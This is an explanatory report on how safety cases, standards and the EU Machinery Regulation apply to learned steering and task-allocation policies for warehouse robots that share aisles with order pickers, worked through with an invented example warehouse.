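# Certifying the safety of opaque automated systems that work near people

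## What has to be shown safe, and what makes it hard

Certifying a machine as safe means showing, before people have to rely on it, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The manufacturer and the employer who installs the machine share this work, and for some machines an independent body checks the result. The methods were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Robots, vehicles and the systems that assign work in warehouses now often run on software that learns its behaviour from data. The people responsible for such a system can test it, limit it and record what it does, but they often cannot say why it made a particular decision.

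A system's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. Some policies are a few lines of hand-written code, such as an instruction to stop if anything comes within a metre. The policies that are hard to show safe are mostly neural networks, which are long lists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on example data or, in reinforcement learning, until trial and error earns a high numerical reward. A policy is *opaque* when nobody can trace its individual decisions to reasons that a person could check.

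*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop that senses, understands, decides and acts. The system can use learned components for understanding, deciding, or both. A robot that drives over a foot may have failed to recognize the foot, or it may have recognized it and chosen a bad path anyway. These faults look the same from the outside but need different remedies, so it matters where the learned components are.

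*Safety of machinery* (2010), a general design standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and *risk* as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A robot moving towards a person it has not detected is a hazard. The risk depends on the robot's speed and weight, and also on *exposure*, which is how often people come near it, how close they come and how long they stay. Putting the same robot behind a fence greatly lowers the risk by reducing exposure, even though the robot is no better at detecting people. ISO adds that exposure can lead to harm at once or over time, which matters for work that wears people down.

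All of this holds only for an *operating domain*, meaning the places, speeds, tasks and conditions in which someone claims the system is safe. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that faces different hazards in a factory than in a retirement home, even though the robot itself is physically identical. They also mention London's Docklands Light Railway, whose driverless trains have a good safety record, partly because barriers keep people off the track. Nobody can say whether a robot is safe without knowing where it will be used, so a safety case, the structured argument that presents the evidence, always specifies a particular use and place.

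### An example warehouse

The example throughout is an invented warehouse where 40 mobile robots and 25 order pickers share the same aisles. The pickers take goods from the shelves and the robots carry them away. The site runs 6,000 hours a year, so the fleet accumulates 240,000 robot-hours a year. A learned *allocation policy* decides which robot or worker does which job, where and when. It reassigns jobs every ten seconds, or 2.16 million times a year. A separate learned policy, the *steering policy*, moves each robot.

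The example warehouse's setup is ordinary. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) describes fleet software that handles up to 100 robots. At a much larger scale, Amazon Robotics trained one of the robot-movement forecasting models in *DeepFleet* (2025) on about 5 million robot-hours of data. The example warehouse would need nearly 21 years to produce that much.

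Learned versions of both policies also exist, but the evidence for them is still preliminary. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sends containers to human and robotic workstations, and evaluated it in simulation. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) tested theirs on physical robots with the arms switched off.

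### Two layers, and how each one injures people

Abdalwhab and colleagues use a single learned policy to choose the task and drive to it. *CARVS* (2026), a planning method for warehouses that robots share with people, is designed to keep task assignment separate from path planning. The split is therefore a design choice, but it is worth making in a safety analysis even when the software combines the two layers, because they lead to injury in different ways.

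Bad steering can hurt people through contact. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, which covers instruments for measuring the force of a robot on a body, lists the general cases: the robot crushes a person against an obstacle, pushes them into another dangerous machine, or strikes them with itself or its load. Bad steering can also cause falls without contact, as when a picker jumps back from a robot and trips over a pallet. Severe injuries from mobile robots are mainly broken legs and feet, according to *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of American accident reports.

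An allocation policy can harm people without touching them. It sets the pace of work, because the next job arrives when the software issues it. It also distributes the strain, so one picker may get the heavy items from the bottom shelves all afternoon while another gets the light ones. The policy can also cause crowding by sending many robots or staff to the same place. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* notes that high-demand areas turn into bottlenecks when this happens. The European Union's Machinery Regulation recognises some of this, since its design principles for minimising fatigue and stress include avoiding a work rate that the machine determines.

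Robots can also endanger people by surprising them, which usually involves both layers. Suppose a picker sees a robot go past down an aisle and steps out behind it. At that moment the allocation policy gives the robot a different job. The steering policy turns the robot around, correctly and within its speed limit, and the picker stumbles, even though no component was faulty.

The number of missed detections also depends on both layers, because it is the steering policy's miss rate multiplied by the number of close passes the allocation policy creates. If the steering policy fails to detect a person once in every 100,000 close passes (a made-up figure), and the allocation policy sends robots and pickers past each other 50 times an hour, there will be 300,000 close passes and about three missed detections a year. A new allocation policy that fills orders faster by concentrating work in fewer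 aisles might raise the close passes to 200 an hour, and the missed detections to twelve a year. A certificate that covered only the robots would still look valid, because they would detect people as reliably as before.

There is little reason to expect an allocation policy to avoid this by itself. Sengupta and colleagues name processing speed, resource use and use of space as competing objectives, subject to operational constraints. Training on such goals reduces close passes only by accident unless avoiding them is also a goal. Better driving cannot make up for poor allocation either. In the simulations in *CARVS*, fast path planning alone did not guarantee that many tasks were completed, and task assignment also had to account for congestion. That result concerns throughput, but people get hurt in the same congestion.

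### Why the usual trace breaks

Conventional software certification depends on documented links between requirements, code and tests. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is the most explicit example. Engineers write down what a function must do, break that into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and test the code against its requirement. They must be able to trace each requirement to its code and all code back to a requirement, so that they can find code that no requirement covers. They then check the tests by measuring how much of the code was exercised.

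A robot may be required to slow to walking pace within three metres of a person. Somebody can point to the lines of hand-written code that make it do this, but nobody can do the same for a steering network, because the behaviour is spread across the same weights that handle everything else the network learned. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

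The coverage measure also fails. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Ordinary testing also relies on one test to represent a class of similar cases. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) found it unclear, in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, how to define such classes for neural networks.

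A more basic problem, which better tools would not remove, is that engineers tend to use machine learning when they cannot write the requirement. "Detect people" is useless as a specification because it does not mention cases such as a picker who is crouching, half hidden by a trolley or carrying a box in front of her face. The training data supply these details, and Delseny and colleagues suggest that one could regard the data as the detailed requirements. If so, checking the requirements means checking the data, for which the older standards have no procedure.

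With a trained neural network, the uncertainty is about whether training delivered what the engineers wanted, and how the network will respond to a situation slightly unlike the ones anybody tried. Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, the same sensor recording will produce the same command unless the designers deliberately add randomness. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is right, citing a European aviation report, that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical. But it also says that a trained neural network breaks the assumption that the same input gives the same output, which is wrong for most deployed networks.

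Opacity alone does not rule out certification. Aircraft already carry commercial processors so complex that certifiers treat them partly as black boxes. Delseny and colleagues explain that this works because the same chip has served for years in many devices and a fixed instruction set defines exactly what can go into it. A policy trained for one company's warehouse has little history, and no fixed set defines its inputs, which depend on whatever happens on the warehouse floor.

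Aviation's replacement for the old trail is nearly ready and quite narrow. The work programme in EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026 for the new standard, ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE had planned for June 2026. The 2025 draft covered only networks that had learned from labelled examples and no longer learn, and only up to the middle of the five-step criticality scale. An analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. An aviation standard would not govern a warehouse anyway, but it is notable that aviation has put off reinforcement learning, the technique behind both of the learned systems above.

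### Explaining, foreseeing and bounding

People who ask for a system they can understand may want an explanation of a past decision, a way to predict what it will do next, or an assurance that it will always stay within limits. Official texts tend to combine these requests. The European Union, for example, asks that certain autonomous machines communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". A picker can use information about the machine's next action while walking, but the reason for that action is mostly useful to an engineer the next day.

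An *explanation* accounts for why a policy made a decision, and it usually comes afterwards. In the stumbling case above, a log might show that the robot turned round because a customer had cancelled an order. That could lead to a good repair, such as banning reassignments while a person is within five metres, but it would have come too late to help the picker. Explaining every decision is also impractical. The allocation policy runs 360 rounds an hour, so at one minute per round, reading the explanations would keep six people busy for as long as the warehouse was open.

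*Predictability* is how well a person nearby can foresee a robot's next move, whether or not they know the reasons for it. If the robot always flashes a lamp for two seconds before it turns, pickers will learn to rely on the lamp, regardless of what happens inside the network. A predictable robot can still be unsafe, for example if it always crosses the main aisle at full speed.

Predictability also depends on what one is predicting. The best *DeepFleet* model forecast robot movements sixty seconds ahead, on floors and days not included in its training. Its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was within 3.4% of the actual figure. But its predicted paths for individual robots were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, even after the evaluators aligned the timing of the two as closely as possible. This accuracy may be good enough for a site manager, but a picker needs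 to know what one robot will do over the next few seconds and has no model to consult.

*Bounded behaviour* means that some quantity cannot pass a limit, whichever decision the policy makes. This can hold even if nobody understands the policy. Delseny and colleagues describe ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which a 3-megabyte network could replace 2 gigabytes of tables. A proof tool called Reluplex established, among other things, that the network never raises a strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. The proof covers every input in the stated range, including those no one would have thought to test, but it does not explain any individual alert. Reluplex could handle only networks of moderate size and properties of a fairly simple mathematical form.

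It is easy to mistake a good record for a guaranteed bound. The tote policy of Sengupta and colleagues satisfied all its constraints in simulation, but they note that their theory does not guarantee this. Although the simulation results are useful evidence, nothing in the method would stop the policy from violating its constraints in circumstances that the simulator never produced.

Bounds also protect only against what they measure. A speed cap makes a collision less severe, but it doesn't protect a picker on a stepladder who is startled by an erratic robot. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a system can look competent at each step while hidden risk accumulates. Their warning is about robot arms, but it applies at least as well to task allocation. In the example warehouse, each ten-second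 assignment may be acceptable on its own, and a cap on the weight of a single lift would allow all of them even if the same picker got three hundred in an afternoon. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to each person's running total.

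## How a safety case is built for a learned system

A cap on each picker's running total of heavy lifts is useful as evidence only if somebody can explain which injuries it prevents and why it is low enough. In a safety case, a manufacturer or employer gives such explanations for the whole system so that an assessor can look for mistakes.

Makers of simpler machines can avoid much of this work by following a checklist. They rate each safety function by the risk it controls, and functional safety standards list measures for each rating. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why such lists are poorly suited to learned software. The standards do not state how effective their software measures are, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for neural networks is as good as the old ones. The failure targets are also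 very strict. The highest rating allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, while Adler and Klaes put model error rates on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000. Adler and Klaes therefore want engineers to argue, for each system, that the chosen measures are enough.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an item, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

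Suppose the claim is that a robot will stop before it touches a picker who steps out of a side aisle. The evidence is a test report showing that the scanner detects people up to 2 metres away and that the robot stops within one second, after travelling 0.9 metres. The argument seems to be that 0.9 is less than 2, which leaves out the picker's movement. A picker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres in that second, so together they cover 2.5 metres. The claim is false even though every measurement in the report is correct, and the mistake is easy to spot once somebody writes the argument down.

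Engineers often draw larger cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. A rectangle represents a claim, which GSN calls a goal. Arrows lead down from it to sub-goals, and eventually to circles that represent evidence. A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals states the strategy for supporting the goal, such as "argue over each hazard in turn". Shapes at the side give the context and assumptions, such as a dry floor or a top walking speed. A small diamond under a goal marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

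*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also uses GSN for patterns, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for a particular system's details. Patterns save effort, but a reused argument can be dangerous if it does not suit the new system. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping arguments about risk apart from arguments about confidence. The risk argument covers the stopping distance, while the reasons to trust the measuring equipment go in the confidence argument. This makes it easier to see which parts of a long document describe something that protects the picker.

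### AMLAS, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York use safety case patterns in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers follow its six stages while they develop a learned component, and produce the part of the safety case that covers it. The worked example is camera software that finds stop signs for a driverless car.

1. Scoping. The engineers describe the component, the system around it and the operating domain, and work out what the component must achieve. This produces safety requirements that do not mention machine learning. In the example, the software must detect a stop sign in 95% of camera frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
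2. Machine-learning requirements. The engineers translate these into scores that a model can achieve in a test, and check the translation by expert review or simulation. The example sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects. The model must reach it in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
3. Data. The engineers specify and collect the data, then check that it is relevant, accurate, complete and balanced between types of sign. They produce separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, a log of where the data came from, and a report justifying the data requirements. The pictures in the example came from Germany, so someone had to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. There were also too few pictures of heavy rain, and the engineers added artificial ones.
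4. Learning. The developers train several candidate models and choose among those that pass the internal tests. They keep the chosen model, the test results and a log of the reasons for each design decision.
5. Verification. Testers independent of the developers try the model on data that played no part in its development. They include especially hard cases, such as fog combined with a half-hidden sign in low light. For small enough networks they can add a proof, for instance that slight changes to a picture will not change the answer. This stage produces the verification results and a justification of the data behind them.
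6. Deployment. The engineers install the model on the real hardware and repeat the tests, because the car's computer may store the weights less precisely. They produce the integration test results and a log of assumptions to monitor in service.

Engineers are likely to make mistakes when they translate a requirement into test scores. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not by itself mean that the software finds signs in 95% of frames, so the engineers still have to show that the 0.90 threshold is strict enough. Even if the software does reach 95%, it could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass if the testers pool the frames from many signs.

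AMLAS suits the part of a warehouse robot's steering policy that recognises people, if that part learned from labelled pictures. It suits the allocation policy less well. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and they list reinforcement learning as future work. A policy that learns by trial and error has no labels to check for accuracy.

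One attempt to apply AMLAS to reinforcement learning involved a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The requirements were very hard to state because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on which treatments were unsafe. A warehouse operator would likewise have to get agreement on which job assignments are unsafe before it could test the allocation policy for safety.

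### Whole products: UL 4600 and Waymo

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It covers the complete product, including any learned components. As Loba and colleagues note, it contains criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for building one. For example, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which covers the draft put to a vote, explains that a manufacturer who claims a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there.

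Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare UL 4600 with older car standards. Car makers have usually treated a vehicle as safe if no single hazard was too risky, whereas UL 4600 addresses the total risk from all hazards. For example, twenty hazards that each injure someone once in a hundred years add up to an injury every five years. UL 4600 also covers losses other than injury, such as property damage. But it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define "safe" as well as to argue that the product meets that definition.

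UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a way to keep the case valid throughout the product's life. Engineers attach a measurement to a claim or assumption in the case and use it to check in service whether that claim or assumption is still true. If the warehouse's case assumes at most 50 close passes an hour and an independent count shows 80, that part of the case has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

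Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, organises its own safety case. It reports that the industry has no consensus on how to build one (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from car safety standards, which define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable under society's moral concepts. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards relevant to this claim into three groups. Architectural hazards include a blind spot between sensors, behavioural hazards include driving too close to other road users, and operational hazards include an intruder getting into the car.

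*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) divides Waymo's safety case into branches, one for each of twelve acceptance criteria. Several criteria concern driving performance. Waymo tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. It also predicts crash rates per million miles, checks compliance with traffic rules, and measures how often cars stop where they obstruct others. Other criteria concern the engineering process, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analysis and dealt with known problems on time. Waymo looks at individual events as well as average rates, because a good average can hide a failure that occurs every time in one rare situation.

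The owner of each method reports on the new software, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Nobody combines the twelve results into a single score, which Favarò and colleagues consider impossible at present for such different risks. The board also limits how many miles the fleet may drive, where it may drive, and how quickly it receives the new release. These limits keep the consequences small while the company finds out whether its predictions were right. A warehouse could similarly try a new allocation policy on five robots during the quietest shift.

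The 2025 paper leaves out the pass marks, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo tests but not which result would stop a release. They can examine Waymo's crash record more easily.

### How much risk is acceptable

Three kinds of acceptance criterion are common. An absolute target sets a maximum rate of harm, such as one serious injury in a hundred years. A human comparison requires the machine to be no more dangerous than people doing the same job. The ALARP principle, a legal duty in Britain, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the protection it gives.

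The same machine can meet one of these criteria and fail another. With 50 close passes an hour, the robots in the example warehouse fail to detect about three people a year. Suppose one missed detection in a hundred leads to a serious injury, so that the robots cause 0.03 serious injuries a year. Suppose also that the absolute target is 0.01 a year, that forklifts with human drivers used to cause 0.05 a year, and that an affordable second sensor would halve the missed detections. All of these figures are invented.

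| System | Serious injuries a year | Absolute target | Human comparison | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 close passes an hour, one sensor | 0.03 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 50 close passes an hour, two sensors | 0.015 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 15 close passes an hour, one sensor | 0.009 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The two-sensor system satisfies ALARP only if cutting the close passes to 15 an hour would reduce output by more than anyone could reasonably demand. An operator who made that cut anyway would meet the absolute target but still couldn't justify leaving out the cheap sensor.

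ALARP sets no upper limit on risk, so an employer could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still run a dangerous machine. British nuclear practice therefore adds a limit above which a risk is unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, as Anderson and Dennis (2023) explain in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*.

Comparing robots with human drivers can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, a problem Koopman and Widen list for driverless cars. Suppose forklifts caused 0.05 serious injuries a year, 0.03 to drivers and 0.02 to pickers. Robots that cause 0.03 a year, all to pickers, are safer in total but 50% more dangerous for pickers. A good average may not satisfy a regulator either. Koopman and Widen mention an American recall of driving software that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles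 an hour. The regulator objected to that behaviour and did not need to weigh it against the vehicle's overall record.

Adler and Klaes want a safety case to show that the model meets a failure target and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Engineers should first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the harm when the model fails. Improvements during design and training then help to show that the risk is ALARP, while tests on fresh data show whether the model meets the target.

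### A small safety case for the warehouse

The same structure works for the example warehouse, with an addition for the allocation policy. The top claim is that the robots and the allocation policy are acceptably safe for the 25 pickers, in the present layout and at robot speeds up to 1.5 metres a second. "Acceptably safe" means that there are at most 0.01 serious collision injuries a year, no picker does more than a set amount of lifting work, and every reasonable safety measure has been taken. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

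| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A simple scanner and brake, separate from the learned policies, prevent at least two of every three serious injuries that missed detections would otherwise cause. | Stopping tests with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor; trials with people in the positions where the steering policy fails; a design review showing that no policy can switch off the brake |
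| The steering policy misses at most one person in 100,000 close passes, and no affordable improvement remains. | The products of the AMLAS stages; tests on fresh data from this warehouse; a record of the improvements that engineers tried |
| The allocation policy creates at most 50 close passes an hour and keeps each picker's lifting total under the limit. | Limits in conventional code that the policy cannot override; replays of the busiest days; counts from the operating logs |
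| The other three sub-claims stay true in service. | Indicators with alarm levels; a named person who can slow or stop the fleet; a rule that new software or a new layout reopens the case |

If nothing else intervened, the steering policy's three misses a year would lead to 0.03 serious injuries, so the scanner and brake must prevent two-thirds of those to reduce the figure to 0.01. Trials of the scanner and brake must concentrate on the people the steering policy misses, because someone crouching behind a trolley may be invisible to both the policy and the scanner. A good success rate in ordinary tests would not prove that the scanner and brake can prevent enough of these injuries.

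Anderson and Dennis also rely on a simple guard in their safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. When whiskers around the robot touch an obstacle, they press switches that cut the power to its propellers. A more sophisticated robot could steer around the obstacle, but this guard is simple enough for engineers to make firm claims about how it will behave and how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis thought engineers could use the guard straight away, but considered it infeasible to base a safety claim on the robot's learned image classifier.

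None of the four sub-claims in the warehouse example depends on explaining an individual decision, although explanations might help engineers find *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater here is that the robots count their own close passes. A robot that does not detect a picker will not log the close pass, so the steering policy looks better than it is.

To provide an independent count, the pickers wear radio tags, and a separate system records each time a robot comes close to one. One month of records would expose a large undercount, but it would cover only about 25,000 close passes, too few to confirm a rate of one miss in 100,000, so the tags would have to stay in use. The tags also do not cover visitors, so the operator would have to keep untagged people out of the aisles or produce separate evidence for them.

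### The dispute over safety cases

Critics of safety cases often cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod, which had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the case as a paperwork exercise.

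Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards this as a general weakness of the method. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest (confirmation bias). She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) describe in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* how the order of work can make the bias worse. Engineers who collect evidence before writing the argument build the argument around what they already have. In the experience of Loba and colleagues, this practice is widespread in the car industry.

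Learned components also add paperwork. AMLAS has 18 activities and 36 labelled inputs and products for a single component. Adler and Klaes say that people with a strong background in both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare, so a company may struggle to find someone to write the case, let alone a second person to audit it.

Explicit defeaters are the most direct reply to Leveson, because they make it somebody's job to look for reasons the system is unsafe. They help only if that person knows the warehouse well and loses nothing by finding a problem. For example, a defeater about robots that count their own close passes is more likely to come from someone who has worked with the logs than from an auditor who sees only the finished diagram.

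Independent assessors are another safeguard. At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods write the case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them are internal to the company. Favarò and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, hope that publishing Waymo's approach will counter the belief that safety cases include only favourable information. Publishing the method alone cannot settle that, because readers would need to see the results to know whether the case includes unfavourable ones.

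Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the case together with the system and to keep revising it in service. Paterson and colleagues report one case where this worked. After AMLAS was applied to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, monitoring in clinical use revealed that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, and its discovery led to a new look at the hazard analysis. Such revisions depend on knowing when the system has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers of large AI models may update them outside the owner's control, and a warehouse that rents its fleet software could face the same problem.

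There is little evidence either way on whether safety cases reduce harm. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but not that a checklist would have prevented the fire. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer, not abolishing them. Supporters mainly have examples of engineers completing a case. For AMLAS, these include pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and the medical systems, and Paterson and colleagues describe them as some evidence that the method is applicable. Showing that the method prevents injuries would require a comparison with similar systems certified in another way.

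Assessors also lack objective criteria for deciding whether a safety case is good enough, a problem discussed by the experts whom Adler and Klaes consulted. Some researchers have tried to calculate a numerical confidence in the whole argument, but a review that Adler and Klaes cited found no plausible justification for relying on such numbers when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the warehouse's safety case and have no accepted calculation to settle the disagreement.

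## What machinery law and robot standards require

In Europe, the manufacturer usually decides whether a machine can go on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial and warehouse robots, while other laws cover road vehicles. Its Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which describe what a machine must achieve. Most technical details are left to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards, but authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

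### Who certifies what

The manufacturer assesses the risks, removes or reduces them, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to check this before the sale unless Annex I of the Regulation lists the type of machine. Authorities can ask for the file for at least ten years afterwards, including the source code if they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which does not describe the weights of a neural network. An inspector could read the program that runs a steering network and still not know how the robot will react to a crouching picker.

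Annex I lists the machines and components that may need a check by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do this work. The body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect a single machine. Products in Part A of the annex always need this check. For products in Part B, such as circular saws and devices that detect people, manufacturers can certify their own work if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

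An integrator who connects robots, chargers and fleet software into one system is legally its manufacturer. The integrator's risk assessment must include the risks that arise when the machines interact. In the example warehouse, this assessment should include the number of close passes, because the company that built the robots cannot know it. Suppliers often sell a robot arm without a gripper or a task, as "partly completed machinery". They declare only that the arm meets the requirements relevant at that stage, and the integrator deals with the rest.

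The employer's duties come mainly from workplace law, but an employer who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. Suppose the warehouse's operator installs a new allocation policy that raises the number of close passes from 50 to 200 an hour. This meets most of the definition, because it is a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that increases an existing risk. But the change must also make certain new protection necessary, such as guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system. The operator could argue that the robots' existing scanners are still enough, and so avoid a new assessment even though missed detections would rise from three a year to twelve.

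### Whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen model

Part A of Annex I includes safety components that rely on machine learning to perform safety functions and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

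A learned system that does not perform a safety function is therefore outside Part A. The maker of a warehouse robot could say that the learned steering policy only drives the robot, and that a conventional scanner and brake protect people. Beckers (2025) recommends a similar approach in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine safety. Manufacturers can already use AI for assistance functions that do not formally contribute to reducing risk, but it is currently difficult to prove rigorously that an AI system is safe.

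A maker who claims that the learned policy has no safety function cannot rely on that policy in the safety argument. The small safety case for the example warehouse does rely on it, because meeting the injury target depends on the steering policy's miss rate as well as on the scanner and brake. A maker who used this safety case could hardly claim that the policy has no safety function.

Sources disagree about whether a model that stopped learning before it was sold can be "self-evolving". In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) read the term as covering only systems that keep learning in use. Two of them work at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a system trained beforehand also qualifies if its design lets it adapt its behaviour on the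 basis of that training. Companies that sell assessments would get more work under this reading.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. Annex III refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and to changes during its "learning phase", and neither expression suits a network whose weights are fixed. Intertek's reading would also make "self-evolving" nearly redundant, since almost every learned policy responds differently to different inputs. But the reasons behind the rule support Intertek to some extent. Freezing a network does not make it less opaque, and Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the Regulation's preamble justifies stricter rules partly by the "opacity" of these systems.

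The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation may help, but it is late and will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's page updated in November 2026, reports that the Commission guide's drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions by October.

A device that detects people is in Part B, so its maker can avoid assessment by a notified body only by fully applying suitable harmonised standards. Wolny and colleagues explain that, even on the narrower reading, a frozen person detector could need a notified body simply because no such standard exists. For the example warehouse, the rules apply roughly as follows.

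| Part of the system | Does a notified body have to assess it? |
|---|---|
| Conventional scanner that stops the robot | Only if harmonised standards do not cover everything relevant, or the maker does not follow them |
| Learned person detector that stops the robot and keeps learning | Yes |
| The same detector, frozen before sale | Yes on Intertek's reading; otherwise the same rule as for the conventional scanner |
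| Learned steering policy with no safety function | No |
| Learned allocation policy with no safety function | No |

### What Annex III demands in a shared aisle

Three points in Annex III are directly relevant to opaque robots that work near people. Under point 1.1.6, on ergonomics, a manufacturer must, "where relevant", adapt a machine with self-evolving behaviour or logic that is designed for varying levels of autonomy so that it responds to people "adequately and appropriately". It can respond through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

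This protects the pickers less than it seems to. The Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A picker who only shares an aisle with a robot does none of these things, so the Regulation calls the picker an "exposed person". The maker could therefore show the robot's planned actions only on a supervisor's screen, and have the robot just respond appropriately to pickers, such as by slowing down. Mahler also notes the distinction between people and operators, and suggests that some settings may need further categories, such as patients or family members.

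The requirement concerns planned actions, so it does not entitle anyone to an explanation afterwards. It also sets no test for whether the stated reason is the real one. A message such as "turning round: new job" might be enough, even if nobody could say why the allocation policy had reassigned the job.

Point 1.2.1, on control systems, requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to enable the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems. Each piece of data must be kept for one year, solely to show that the machine complies with Annex III if a national authority makes a reasoned request. A separate rule, which applies whether or not a machine is self-evolving, requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

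Such records could be very useful to an investigator, because an engineer with the sensor data and the exact version of a frozen network could often replay a decision and test what would have changed it. But the Regulation does not specify which data to record, and the duty covers only safety systems. In the case of the picker who stumbled when a robot was reassigned and turned round, the scanner's log might show that nobody was close enough to trigger a stop. No log would have to record why the allocation policy gave the robot a new job, because that policy has no safety function. The provision also gives the picker no right to see the data, although Mahler notes that other laws might require its disclosure.

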